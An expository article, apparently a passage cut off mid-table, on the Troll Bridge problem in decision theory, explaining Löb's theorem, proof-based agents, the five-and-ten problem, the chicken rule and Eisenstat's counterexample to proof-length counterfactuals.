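# The Troll Bridge problem and counterfactuals that depend on an agent's belief in its own soundness

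## How an agent can reason by proof about its own actions

Troll Bridge is a problem in decision theory about agents that reason about their own reliability. A traveller wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will destroy it only if the traveller crosses for a bad reason, such as unsound logic. Several kinds of idealised agent, some choosing by mathematical proof and others by probability, can derive that crossing would be disastrous, so they turn back even though the bridge would have held. Sam Eisenstat found the result, and Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) is an accessible introduction to it. It serves mainly as a counterexample to theories of what "would happen" if an agent acted in a certain way.

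The derivation requires a little logic and a particular kind of agent. Both come from an older puzzle about programs with access to their own source code. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did much of the work on that puzzle.

### Choosing when only one choice will happen

Suppose a computer program has to pick an action, and both the program and its surroundings are deterministic. To choose well, the program must compare what would happen under each option, even though it will take only one. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, note that asking what would happen if the program took a different action seems ill-defined at first glance, but that the program still faces the question. Its code already determines the choice, but the program can't skip the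 comparison, because the comparison is part of how the code determines it.

Let A be the action the program outputs and U the utility it receives, a number that measures how well things turn out. The obvious way to write "if I do a, I get u" in logic is the ordinary implication A = a → U = u. This implication is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false, so if the program does not do a, the implication is true for every u. For someone who stays at home, "if I go out, I find a fortune" and "if I go out, I am struck by lightning" are both true in this sense, so neither helps them decide whether to go out.

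These empty implications can make an action look better than it is as easily as worse. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a program that always outputs Low, in an environment that pays 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. The program provably never outputs Med, so the implication "if it outputs Med, it gets 3" is also provable. A procedure that ranks actions by provable implications may then identify Med as the program's best action.

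Decision theorists have two standard ways of saying what would happen. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent treats each action as a piece of evidence and asks how good the world looks on the assumption that it takes that action. It picks the action with the highest conditional expected utility,

E[U | A = a] = Σᵤ u · P(U = u | A = a), where P(U = u | A = a) = P(U = u and A = a) / P(A = a).

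Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent evaluates an action only by what it would cause. In the version based on Judea Pearl's causal graphs, the agent removes the links to the action from its causes, sets the action to *a*, and works out the effects.

EDT and CDT both run into trouble once the agent is part of the world it reasons about. If an EDT agent is certain it will not do a, then P(A = a) = 0, and calculating the expected utility of a means dividing zero by zero. A little uncertainty makes the expected utility defined, but it can still be wrong. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that will take its best action only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Conditional on taking that action, the agent has been damaged, so the action looks worse than it is. CDT overlooks connections that are logical but not causal. Suppose two identical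 programs each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Neither program's choice causes the other's, so a CDT agent holds the other's choice fixed and defects, even though the two programs must make the same choice.

An agent that reasons by proof can prove that its twin's output equals its own, and therefore that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. This approach is attractive because the agent finds its copies through its proofs, so nobody has to tell it where they are.

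### Provability and Löb's theorem

The logic is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Programs and proofs are finite strings of symbols, which can be coded as numbers, so PA can express claims about what a program outputs and about what PA itself proves. □P means "P is provable in PA", and ⊥ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, so □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent. An inconsistent PA would prove every sentence, because anything follows from a contradiction.

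Three facts about □ matter here, all of them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*:

- Provable things are provably provable. If PA proves P, then PA proves □P. PA also proves the general implication □P → □□P.
- Provability passes through implication: PA proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- If PA is consistent, it cannot prove ¬□⊥, the sentence that expresses its consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

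In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a proof that if PA proves □P → P, then PA already proves P. This may be surprising, since □P → P only amounts to "if PA proves P, then P is true". In symbols, Löb's theorem is □(□P → P) → □P.

The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts from a self-referential sentence. Gödel showed how to construct, for any P, a sentence B that PA proves equivalent to "if B is provable, then P". Now suppose PA proves □P → P.

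1. PA proves B → (□B → P). Provability passes through implication, so PA proves □B → (□□B → □P).
2. PA also proves □B → □□B. Together with line 1 this gives □B → □P.
3. By the supposition, □P → P. So PA proves □B → P.
4. But □B → P is equivalent to B, so PA proves B, and therefore PA proves □B.
5. From lines 3 and 4, PA proves P.

Readers who find this proof too much like a trick may prefer the one in *A Proof of Löb's Theorem using Computability Theory*, which uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem instead. Since PA proves □P → P, the system formed by adding ¬P to PA as an axiom proves ¬□P, meaning that PA does not prove P. This system also proves that if PA does not prove P, then adding ¬P to PA causes no contradiction. It therefore proves its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent system can do. Since PA with ¬P added is inconsistent, PA proves P.

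MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announces Patrick LaVictoire's introduction to Löb's theorem, quotes his explanation of why a theorem about arithmetic matters for decisions. He says it illustrates the kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. By the theorem, to prove P, it is enough to prove that a proof of P would make P true. Unlike a proof about prime numbers, a proof about an agent that acts on proofs very often makes its conclusion true.

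### An agent that acts on proofs

Vladimir Slepnev formulated a precise agent of this kind in 2011. In the form that *From halting oracles to modal logic* gives it, the agent does the following:

1. Write down every sentence of the form A = a → U = u, for the finitely many available actions a and possible utilities u.
2. Find all the sentences on the list that PA proves.
3. Among these, pick one with the highest u, and take its action a.
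4. If PA proves none of them, take some default action.

A and U stand for the outputs of two programs, the agent and its environment. The agent has the source code of both. (A program can contain its own source code through a technique called quining.) No ordinary program can carry out step 2 in full, because a search for a proof that does not exist never ends. Theorists therefore either give the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether PA proves a given sentence, or let the agent search for a very long time and then stop.

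The agent began as a version of updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent picks the policy that would have looked best before it made any observations. People still call it "modal UDT" or MUDT, but Demski prefers "proof-based decision theory" because he thinks updatelessness is not central to it.

Whether the agent chooses well depends on whether the implications it finds are useful or empty. Step 3 has to be designed carefully, because a slightly cruder agent that acts on whichever suitable proof it finds can fail at a very easy problem.

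### The five-and-ten problem

A five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill lie on a table. The agent may take one, and it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write the case as two short programs, which amount to this:

```
Universe U:  if A = 10, return 10
             if A = 5,  return 5

Agent A:     search for a long time for a proof of
                 (A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)
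             with x and y drawn from 0, 5, 10
             if a proof with x > y turns up, return 5
             otherwise return 10
```

The agent takes the ten unless it can prove that the five is better, but if its proof search is long enough, it always takes the five. Let P be the sentence "A = 5 → U = 5, and A = 10 → U = 0".

1. Suppose that PA proves P.
2. Then the agent's search turns up a proof with x = 5 and y = 0, so the agent returns 5.
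3. The universe pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not return 10. So "A = 10" is false, and the second half of P is true as well, in the empty sense.
5. Hence if PA proves P, then P is true. Steps 1 to 4 use nothing beyond the source code of the two programs, so PA can carry them out itself. PA proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

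Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent rejects the ten because it can prove that the ten is worth nothing, and it can prove this only because it rejects the ten. The proof contains no logical error. PA also proves the sensible implication A = 10 → U = 10, directly from the universe's code, and the two implications together prove that the agent does not take the ten, which is true. More reflection would not help the agent, because its own behaviour keeps its false-looking belief about the ten true.

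Demski and Garrabrant admit that the example is a little rigged, since the code favours the five whenever a proof appears. The agent could instead look for any proofs about the outcomes of its actions, trying short proofs first, and then take whichever action looks better. It would then take the ten, because the sensible proofs are very short. But if we replace the universe with a program that behaves identically and is harder to analyse, the sensible proofs grow longer and the spurious one hardly does, so the agent finds the spurious one first. Doubt about the situation does not reliably help either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can go through the same argument within that 95%.

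Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, identifies the self-knowledge that causes the problem in agents that look for a proof about each action separately. Such an agent can infer "I will act on that proof" from "a proof exists that the ten yields 0" only if it knows that it would find this proof before any proof that gives the ten a different value, which it can know if it knows the order of its own search.

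### Playing chicken with the universe

The patch came from Vladimir Nesov. Before considering utilities, the agent checks for each action a whether PA proves that the agent will not take a. If so, the agent takes a immediately. Slepnev called this "playing chicken with the universe", and it is now usually called the chicken rule. It is closely related to the random exploration that learning agents use.

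A sound agent never has to act on this rule, perverse as it sounds. Suppose PA proved that the agent will not take the ten. The agent would then take the ten, and PA would have proved something false. But PA is sound, meaning that what it proves about the natural numbers is true, so it cannot prove this. The same argument applies to every other action. The rule is therefore never triggered, and it only affects what PA can prove about the agent.

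That effect is enough to stop the spurious proof. PA still proves A = 10 → U = 10. If it also proved A = 10 → U = 0, it would prove that the agent does not take the ten, which the chicken rule prevents. The earlier derivation now fails at step 2, which went from "PA proves P" to "the agent takes the five". If PA proves P, it also proves A ≠ 10, and an agent that checks the ten first will then take the ten, making P false. A proof of P therefore no longer makes P true, so Löb's theorem cannot be used to prove P. The agent is left with the two sensible implications and takes the ten.

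The agent that acts on the highest proved utility gets this protection without a separate clause, as Soares and Fallenstein argue in their 2015 paper. If PA proved that the agent will not do a, it would also prove A = a → U = u for every u, including the best outcome on the list. The agent would then either do a, which would make PA unsound, or do another action for which PA proves the best outcome, in which case it has lost nothing. This is why Demski can say that the agent does not fall for problems like five-and-ten.

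Benson-Tilsen has some reservations about the rule, because an agent that uses it seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge on purpose, and it is unclear whether such an agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its own code. But his main result favours the rule. He considers agents with a halting oracle that check the possible utilities for each action in a fixed order, in universes where the payoff depends only on the action taken and PA can prove what each action pays. If the agent's designer knows only which actions and outcomes are possible, the search order that guarantees the best available payoff starts with the highest outcome for every action. He shows that this amounts to playing chicken, and that with any other order the agent passes up the better action in some universe.

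## The bridge, the troll and the proof that crossing is fatal

An agent that takes the action with the highest proved utility solves the five-and-ten problem because it would take the ten if PA ever proved that it will not. Troll Bridge makes this rule dangerous. The agent could cross the bridge only if its logic failed, and the troll blows up the bridge in exactly that case. The agent can work this out, so it concludes that crossing would blow up the bridge.

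### The two programs

In *Troll Bridge*, the traveller can also wade across a stream, which is worse than crossing the bridge safely but better than an explosion. Demski thinks, but is not sure, that the story came from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. An earlier, purely abstract version, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, has no bridge or troll.

Demski's troll acts if and only if the traveller crosses "for a dumb reason", which for a proof-based agent he takes to mean that PA is inconsistent. An agent that trusted an inconsistent PA would cross because of a worthless proof that crossing has a good outcome. In the comments on *Troll Bridge*, Demski explains that he fits the troll's standard to the theory he is criticising. Someone who thinks that proofs are the right way to evaluate actions should agree that an agent with a contradiction in its logic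 is reasoning badly.

With numbers attached, the universe and the agent are these two programs:

```
Universe U:  if A = cross and PA is inconsistent, return -10
             if A = cross and PA is consistent,   return +10
             if A = don't cross,                  return 0

Agent A:     if PA proves (A = cross       → U = 10), return cross
             if PA proves (A = don't cross → U = 10), return don't cross
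             if PA proves (A = cross       → U = 0),  return cross
             if PA proves (A = don't cross → U = 0),  return don't cross
             otherwise                                return don't cross
```

The agent goes through the possible values from high to low, and at each value it checks crossing before not crossing. It has no line for −10 because PA can prove directly from the universe's code that not crossing gives 0, so the search always stops at 0 or earlier. Both programs need a halting oracle. The universe program uses it to check whether PA is consistent, and the agent uses it to check what PA proves.

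### The derivation

C stands for "the agent crosses", and B stands for the sentence C → U = −10, "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". We will show that PA proves □B → B. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves B.

1. Suppose □B, so PA proves that crossing gives −10.
2. Suppose also C, so the agent crosses.
3. Only two lines of the agent's program return "cross". So either □(C → U = 10) or □(C → U = 0).
4. In both cases PA proves two different values for crossing. U has only one value, so PA proves that the agent does not cross: □¬C.
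5. If the agent does not cross, then "if it crosses, U = 10" is true in the empty sense. PA can draw this inference, so □(C → U = 10).
6. By the first line of the agent's program, if PA proves C → U = 10, the agent crosses. PA can prove this about the program. By line 5 and the rule that provable things are provably provable, PA also proves that it proves C → U = 10. Hence □C.
7. PA proves both C and ¬C, so □⊥.
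8. The agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and U = −10.
9. Lines 3 to 8 went from C to U = −10. Dropping the supposition C leaves C → U = −10, which is B.
10. Dropping the supposition □B leaves □B → B.

This argument uses only the two programs and basic facts about provability, so PA can carry it out. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.

The agent therefore has a proof that crossing gives −10 and another that not crossing gives 0. If PA is sound, the agent finds no proof of a better outcome for either action. If PA also proved that crossing gives 10, it would prove ¬C, but the first line of the program would make the agent cross, so PA would have proved something false. A proof that crossing gives 0 would have the same consequence, through lines 4 and 5. If PA proved that not crossing gives 10, it would also prove C, but the program's second line would keep the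 agent off the bridge, so PA would again have proved something false. The agent therefore wades through the stream and gets 0.

*Troll Bridge* skips lines 5 and 6 and goes straight from two proved values to an inconsistency, "by way of 0=-10 or +10=-10". But a consistent theory can prove two implications with the same false first half, even when their second halves conflict. The two values establish only that the agent does not cross. Readers of the post supplied the missing step in the comments. As in the five-and-ten problem, if PA proves that this agent will refuse an action, it also proves that the agent takes it.

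Another reader asked how anyone can draw conclusions from an agent's source code when no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do. In line 3, we assume that the program has returned "cross" and check which of its lines could have returned it, which doesn't require predicting what the program will do.

The proof of Löb's theorem also shows how to construct a proof of B. Its self-referential sentence becomes "if this sentence is provable, then crossing gives −10", and lines 1 to 10 prove □B → B, which the construction needs. An agent that searches through PA's proofs will find this one.

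### Löb's theorem inside a supposition

In the original argument in *Troll Bridge*, Demski makes the two suppositions in the opposite order, first C and then □B. He derives □B → B and applies Löb's theorem while still supposing C. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that this use of the theorem is not valid.

Löb's theorem applies when PA proves □P → P outright. Demski's version instead needs the rule that if PA proves A → (□P → P), then PA proves A → P. Armstrong's counterexample takes A to be □P → P itself. PA then trivially proves A → (□P → P), so the rule would let PA prove (□P → P) → P for any P.

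When P is ⊥, the rule's formula is (□⊥ → ⊥) → ⊥. Since □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the whole formula is equivalent to □⊥. The rule would therefore have PA prove its own inconsistency, which a sound theory cannot do.

Changing the order of the suppositions repairs the argument. The sentences C → (□B → U = −10) and □B → (C → U = −10) are logically equivalent, since each is false only if C and □B are both true and U is not −10. In the second sentence, the part in brackets is B. The whole sentence is therefore □B → B, with C no longer a separate supposition, so Löb's theorem applies.

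Armstrong mentions a valid version of the rule. If PA proves A → (□ₐP → P), where □ₐP means that PA with A added as an axiom proves P, then PA proves A → P. This is Löb's theorem for the enlarged theory, and it applies to the bridge with C as A and U = −10 as P. PA with C added proves U = −10 exactly when PA alone proves C → U = −10, so □ₐP is equivalent to □B here. Armstrong's rule and the reordered suppositions therefore lead to the same proof.

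### Supposing what a consistent PA rules out

Lines 1 to 7 show that □B and C together imply that PA is inconsistent. Nearly everyone believes that PA is consistent, so supposing both may seem unjustified.

But a proof can suppose something impossible. The usual proof that √2 is irrational begins by supposing that it is a fraction. A proof is valid if each line follows from the ones before it, and here each does.

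PA also cannot rule out the supposition if PA is consistent. That would require proving ¬□⊥, the statement that no string of symbols is a PA proof of a contradiction, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem forbids. PA does still prove, for every sentence P, that P and ¬P are not both true, as Demski and another commenter agree in a long exchange under *Troll Bridge*. An agent that reasons in PA can therefore be sure that no ball both stops and keeps rolling, even though it cannot prove that PA is consistent.

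A reasoner can dismiss the supposition if it uses a stronger theory, PA with ¬□⊥ added as an axiom. Applied to the same two programs, this theory proves that □B and C together imply □⊥, which contradicts the added axiom. It also proves □B, because PA does, so it proves that the agent does not cross (¬C). This is correct, and anyone who trusts PA should conclude the same from the outside. It does not help the agent, which searches only for proofs in PA. An agent that searched for proofs in the stronger theory could cross this bridge, but only until the troll started checking that theory for contradictions instead.

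PA itself proves something weaker about the agent. By B, crossing gives −10, and the universe pays −10 only if PA is inconsistent, so C → □⊥. Conversely, an inconsistent PA proves that crossing gives 10, and the agent crosses, so □⊥ → C. Put together, PA proves

C ↔ □⊥.

"The agent crosses" and "PA is inconsistent" are provably equivalent in PA. So an agent that assumes "I cross" to see what follows has in effect assumed "my logic is inconsistent".

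### A check on a chain of worlds

The derivation has many boxes, so a mistake would be easy to overlook. We can check the result independently, without any proofs, by filling in a table from the bottom up.

Logicians often interpret □ in terms of possible worlds. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, □P is true at a world if P is true at every world accessible from it. Provability logic is the logic of □ that captures what PA can prove about provability in PA. Its theorems are exactly the formulas that are true at every world of every finite tree in which each world can access all the worlds further along its branches, but not itself.

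The bridge needs only a very simple case of this. Once C and the values of U are spelled out, they contain nothing but □, ⊥ and words like "and" and "not". Boolos (2010), in *On GL*, calls such sentences letterless and proves that they have a normal form. Whether a letterless sentence is true at a world depends only on how many levels of worlds lie beyond it, so a single chain can replace all the trees. Number the worlds 0, 1, 2 and so on, and apply three rules:

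- □P is true at a world if P is true at all lower-numbered worlds.
- PA proves a sentence if the sentence is true at every world.
- A sentence is true in reality if it is true at every world from some point on.

No worlds lie below world 0, so □P is true there for every P, including ⊥. World 0 is therefore the one where PA is inconsistent. At every higher world, □⊥ is false because ⊥ is false at world 0.

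The agent's program refers to the agent's own action only inside a □, in questions about what PA proves. The answers at one world depend only on lower worlds, so the self-reference is not circular. *A primer on provability logic* gives the general result: a sentence that mentions itself only inside boxes has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence. There is therefore only one way to fill in the table.

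| World | Is PA inconsistent? | First search that succeeds | Action | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | C → U = 10 | cross | −10 |
| 1 | no | ¬C → U = 10 | don't cross | 0 |
| 2 | no | ¬C → U = 0 | don't cross | 0 |
| 3 and above | no | ¬C → U = 0 | don't cross | 0 |

At world 0 every search succeeds. The agent acts on the first one, crosses, and the troll blows up the bridge.

At world 1, what the agent can prove depends only on world 0. The agent crossed there and got −10, so C → U = 10 is false and the first search fails. The agent then searches for a proof of ¬C → U = 10, which is vacuously true at world 0 because the agent crossed. So at world 1 the agent finds an absurd proof that staying off the bridge is worth 10, stays off, and gets 0.

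At world 2 the search for C → U = 10 still fails because of world 0, and so does the search for C → U = 0. The absurd sentence ¬C → U = 10 is now false at world 1, so its search fails too. The search for ¬C → U = 0 succeeds because that sentence is true everywhere, and the agent stays off the bridge for a sensible reason. Nothing changes at higher worlds.

The table confirms the derivation. B is true at world 0, where the agent crosses and gets −10, and at every other world, because the agent does not cross there, so PA proves B. C is true only at world 0, the one world where □⊥ is true, so PA proves C ↔ □⊥. ¬C is false at world 0, so PA does not prove it. The agent refuses to cross at every world from 1 upwards, so it refuses in reality.

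The same calculation shows why the five-and-ten problem turns out differently. Suppose the agent searches for values of 10, then 5, then 0, checking the ten-dollar bill first. At world 0 every search succeeds, so it takes the ten and gets 10, even though its logic is inconsistent there. "If it takes the ten, it gets 0" is therefore false at world 0, so PA can't prove it, and the agent takes the ten at every higher world too. In Troll Bridge, the troll blows up the bridge when the agent crosses at world 0, and that one bad outcome keeps the agent off the bridge at every other world.

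### The bridge would have held

A one-line program that returns "cross" without searching for proofs would collect 10, because PA is in fact consistent and so the troll does nothing. The proof-based agent gets 0 at the same bridge.

Nobody would recommend this program as a way of making decisions, because it would walk onto any bridge at all, including one about to collapse. But it does show that the 10 is available. It also makes for an awkward comparison, especially alongside a program that never crosses:

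| Program | U if PA is consistent | U if PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-based agent | 0 | −10 |
| Always crosses | +10 | −10 |
| Never crosses | 0 | 0 |

The proof-based agent's caution does not protect it from the troll. If PA were inconsistent, its first search would succeed trivially and it would cross anyway. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* makes the same observation about its own agent. Whether or not PA is consistent, the agent does no better than either a program that always crosses or one that never crosses. This comparison holds PA's consistency fixed while varying the program, but the agent treats its own crossing as settling whether PA is consistent.

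PA proves much less about the program that always crosses. "It crosses and gets 10" is false at world 0, and "it crosses and gets −10" is false at world 1, so PA proves neither. It proves only that the program gets 10 if PA is consistent and −10 if not. For the proof-based agent, PA proves that crossing gives −10, even though the troll follows the same rule in both cases. The results differ because the first program crosses whether or not PA is consistent, while the proof-based agent would cross only if PA were inconsistent.

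In *Troll Bridge*, Demski does not object to the agent's refusal to cross, which is distinct from its certainty that crossing would be disastrous. The bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, which an agent reasoning in PA cannot prove, and this agent acts only on what it can prove. It would turn back even without Löb's theorem. If PA had left the result of crossing open, as it does for the program that always crosses, the best value the agent could prove would still be the 0 it gets from the stream.

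The agent's certainty is harder to accept, because an agent that cannot tell whether its logic is consistent should, it seems, be unsure what would happen on the bridge. This agent is sure that the bridge would blow up, and it reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), which restates the problem with a payoff of 1 for a safe crossing and a negative payoff for an explosion, describes it as peculiar that the agent refuses to cross whatever its priors. None of the ten lines in the proof-based agent's derivation mentions how likely PA is to be consistent, so even overwhelming confidence in PA would not change that agent's decision.

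Armstrong questioned whether B counts as the agent's view of what would happen. He pointed out that Löb's theorem only guarantees that some proof of B exists, so we don't know what hypothetical situations the proof involves. Demski replied that the agent has no other way of considering hypothetical situations. It chooses based on what PA can prove follows from each action, so for this agent "what would happen if I crossed" means whatever PA can derive from C.

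## Earlier versions, and how far the result depends on the agent's code

The derivation followed the agent's program line by line, so a small change to the program might get the agent across. Earlier versions of the problem help to settle whether it would, because the oldest is the hardest to escape.

### An action that pays unless the agent provably won't take it

In 2015, four years before Demski's post, Benja Fallenstein published a variant of the five-and-ten problem in which playing chicken works against the agent. With numbers attached, the universe is this program:

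```
Universe U:  if A = 1 and PA proves A ≠ 1,          return 0
             if A = 1 and PA does not prove A ≠ 1,  return 10
             if A = 2,                              return 5
```

The exception in the first line never applies. PA is sound, so it can't prove that an agent won't take an action that the agent does take. Any agent that takes action 1 therefore gets 10, but the agent that acts on the highest proved utility takes action 2 and gets 5.

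Let C now stand for "the agent takes action 1". Suppose that PA proves C → U = 0 and that the agent takes action 1. PA can prove that action 2 yields 5, so the agent's search stops at 5 or earlier, and the agent can only have taken action 1 because PA proved either that action 1 yields 10 or that it yields 5. PA then proves two different values for action 1, so it proves ¬C, which is the condition under which action 1 yields 0. So if PA proves C → U = 0, then C → U = 0 is true. PA can carry out this argument itself, so by Löb's theorem it proves C → U = 0.

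This is the first half of the bridge derivation. On the bridge, the argument reached □¬C at line 4 and needed three more lines to reach □⊥, because the troll checks whether PA is inconsistent. In Fallenstein's universe, the trigger is □¬C itself, so the argument can stop there. The two triggers are equivalent for the agent in the bridge derivation, but not for other agents. For that agent, the three extra lines show that □¬C implies □⊥, and an inconsistent PA proves every sentence, including ¬C.

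Fallenstein explains the result through models of PA, structures in which all of PA's axioms hold. The ordinary natural numbers are one model. Others contain extra, infinitely large "numbers", and in some of these an extra number codes a "proof" of something false. PA proves a sentence exactly when it is true in every model, so a proof-based agent judges an action by what happens in all the models in which it takes that action. Playing chicken ensures that the agent takes action 1 in at least one model. But this agent takes action 1 only in models containing a "proof" that it doesn't, and in those models action 1 yields 0.

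Fallenstein worried less about the lost 5 than about the lack of warning. When PA leaves the result of an action open, someone checking the agent's reasoning can see that the agent is guessing. Here PA proves exactly one value for each action, 0 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. Fallenstein had earlier shown that whenever PA does this, the agent does as well as possible, judged by what PA proves about each action. The agent passes that test here while taking the worse action, so the fault must be in the test, which treats whatever PA proves about an action as what would happen if the agent took it.

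### The conjecture that short proofs are the real ones

A few months later, at a MIRI workshop on decision theory in May 2015, Scott Garrabrant conjectured a different way to decide which implications to believe. If PA can prove that an agent won't take an action, it can prove both that the action yields 10 and that it yields 0, but the two proofs may differ in length. One usually follows directly from the universe's code. The other must first prove that the agent won't take the action, which may require working through the agent's whole decision.

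Garrabrant conjectured that if the shortest proof of φ → ψ is much shorter than any proof of φ → ¬ψ, then ψ is a real counterfactual consequence of φ, meaning that ψ would have been true if φ had been true.

He deliberately left the conjecture informal, without fixing a proof system or saying how much shorter "much shorter" is. There is also no agreed definition of a real counterfactual consequence, and he thought having one would solve many open problems in decision theory. He relied on examples. Computer scientists know that an efficient method for the logic puzzle 3SAT would yield an efficient method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, so P would equal NP. "P = NP" is therefore a real consequence of "3SAT has an efficient method", and "P ≠ NP" is not, whether or not P = NP. Most people at the workshop expected the conjecture to be false. After many failed attempts to find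 a counterexample, they started calling it the "Trolljecture".

According to *Troll Bridge*, this conjecture was the problem's original target. Demski sees proof-length counterfactuals as a generalisation of the chicken rule. Under the chicken rule, PA has no proof that the agent will avoid an action, while proof-length counterfactuals allow such a proof, provided the sensible proofs are shorter.

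### Eisenstat's counterexample

Eisenstat found a counterexample and posted it as a comment under the conjecture, using the full proof-based agent. He then simplified it in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, also from 2015:

```
Universe U:  if A = 1 and PA is consistent,    return 10
             if A = 1 and PA is inconsistent,  return 0
             otherwise                         return 5

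Agent A:     if PA proves (A = 1 → U = 10),    return 1
             otherwise                         return 2
```

The agent needs only one search, to find out whether action 1 yields more than 5, because action 2 obviously yields 5. The payoffs 10, 0 and 5 are equivalent to the bridge problem's 10, −10 and 0, since subtracting 5 from each and doubling the result converts the first set into the second.

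Eisenstat's proof that action 1 yields 0 uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem instead of Löb's theorem. Let S be the sentence "the agent takes action 1 and does not get 0", and let T be PA with S added as an axiom.

1. T proves that PA is consistent, because if PA were inconsistent, action 1 would have paid 0, and S rules that out.
2. T proves □(C → U = 10). By S the agent took action 1, and it does so only if its search succeeds.
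3. Provable things are provably provable, so PA also proves that the search succeeds, and hence that the agent takes action 1. T can follow this reasoning, so T proves □C.
4. From lines 2 and 3, T proves □(U = 10). So T proves that PA proves both halves of S.
5. If PA is consistent and proves S, it does not prove ¬S. In that case, adding S to PA causes no contradiction. T therefore proves that T itself is consistent.
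6. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that. So T is inconsistent, which means that PA proves ¬S, and ¬S is equivalent to C → U = 0.

The second proof of Löb's theorem given earlier works in the same way.

PA has no proof of the opposite, C → U ≠ 0. If PA is inconsistent, the search succeeds trivially, the agent takes action 1, and it gets 0. So C → U ≠ 0 is false in some model of PA. Since C → U = 0 has a short proof and C → U ≠ 0 has none, the conjecture implies that the agent would have got 0. By the same reasoning, it implies that PA would have been inconsistent if the agent had taken action 1.

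Eisenstat thinks both verdicts are wrong, since intuitively the agent would have got 10 and arithmetic would still have been consistent. He allows that someone might prefer to put some probability on each payoff. But he argues that it would still be surprising if the correct account of counterfactuals assigned certainty to the less plausible one. He attributes the problem to a backward inference from the agent's action to the search that caused it.

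A defender could object that the conjecture compares the lengths of two proofs, and here there is only one. Eisenstat's bounded version answers this objection. In it, the agent searches only for proofs up to some length n and then gives up. The misleading argument still works, and its length is O(log n), so it grows no faster than the number of digits in n. This is because the search limit appears in the argument only as a number in the agent's code. Raising n from a million to a trillion lengthens that number from 7 digits to 13.

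PA can now also prove C → U = 10. Running the agent to the end shows that it takes action 2, so C is false and the implication is trivially true. But every proof of this must be longer than n. If a shorter one existed, the agent would find it and take action 1, and PA could prove this by running the agent. Combined with the misleading proof, this would give a proof in PA that action 1 pays both 10 and 0. So if n is a trillion, the right answer takes more than a trillion symbols to prove, while the wrong one has a proof whose length depends on a 13-digit number, and the conjecture picks the wrong one.

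*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to repair the approach by comparing proofs that start from everything we want to hold fixed, even if those assumptions contradict each other. In Eisenstat's example, the assumptions are that PA is consistent and that the agent takes action 1. "U = 10" then follows in a few steps from the universe's code, whereas a proof of "U ≠ 10" has to go through Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and is longer, so the revised rule gives the right answer. However, an update at the top of the post reports that Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too. Proof length measures how much work it takes to prove a sentence, which can vary for reasons unrelated to what depends on what. *Counterfactual Induction* nonetheless builds proof-length counterfactuals into a method for assigning values to mathematical sentences, including sentences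 about impossible worlds.

### Changing the agent's last line

In the comments on *Troll Bridge*, Armstrong argued that the derivation would fail if the last line of the agent's code were "otherwise return cross" instead of "otherwise return don't cross", because the agent could then cross without a proof. He was suspicious of an argument that depended so much on how the agent was built.

Demski replied that if an agent reasons sensibly only with the right default, someone needs a rule for choosing that default in advance, and he doubted that there could be one. He also thought that the troll could adapt by blowing up the bridge if PA is inconsistent or if the agent reaches the last line of its code, since crossing by default is also a dumb reason to cross. He warned that he had not checked the proof for this variant in detail.

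For the agent as written out earlier, though, the last line makes no difference, because the agent's search always stops by the time it gets to 0. PA can prove that the agent never reaches the last line, so the derivation's claim that only two lines could have sent the agent across still holds. Demski's modified troll works against this agent too, since the troll's extra condition never applies. Armstrong also suggested adding searches for a payoff of −10 just above the last line, but the agent never reaches those either. Demski replied that the proof works essentially as usual, and Armstrong agreed.

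To make the default matter, we have to build the agent differently. Suppose it searches for a proof that crossing gives −10, stays off if it finds one, and otherwise crosses. This rule works very badly, although it looks sensibly optimistic. If PA proves that crossing gives −10, the agent stays off, so "if it crosses, it gets −10" is vacuously true. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that crossing gives −10. This argument doesn't depend on the troll, so the agent would refuse to cross even an ordinary bridge. It is misled by the same kind of spurious proof as the agent in the five-and-ten problem.

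### Changing the order of the searches

The order in which the agent checks its options matters much more. The original agent checks crossing before not crossing at each value. Armstrong's more general version left the order open, and Demski sketched an argument that the conclusion holds anyway. The chain of worlds gives a way to check whether it does.

Take the same agent, but at each value let it check not crossing first. It now searches for ¬C → U = 10, then C → U = 10, then ¬C → U = 0, then C → U = 0, where C again means that the agent crosses. Against the original troll, which blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent, the table comes out like this:

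| World | Is PA inconsistent? | First search that succeeds | Action | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | ¬C → U = 10 | don't cross | 0 |
| 1 | no | C → U = 10 | cross | +10 |
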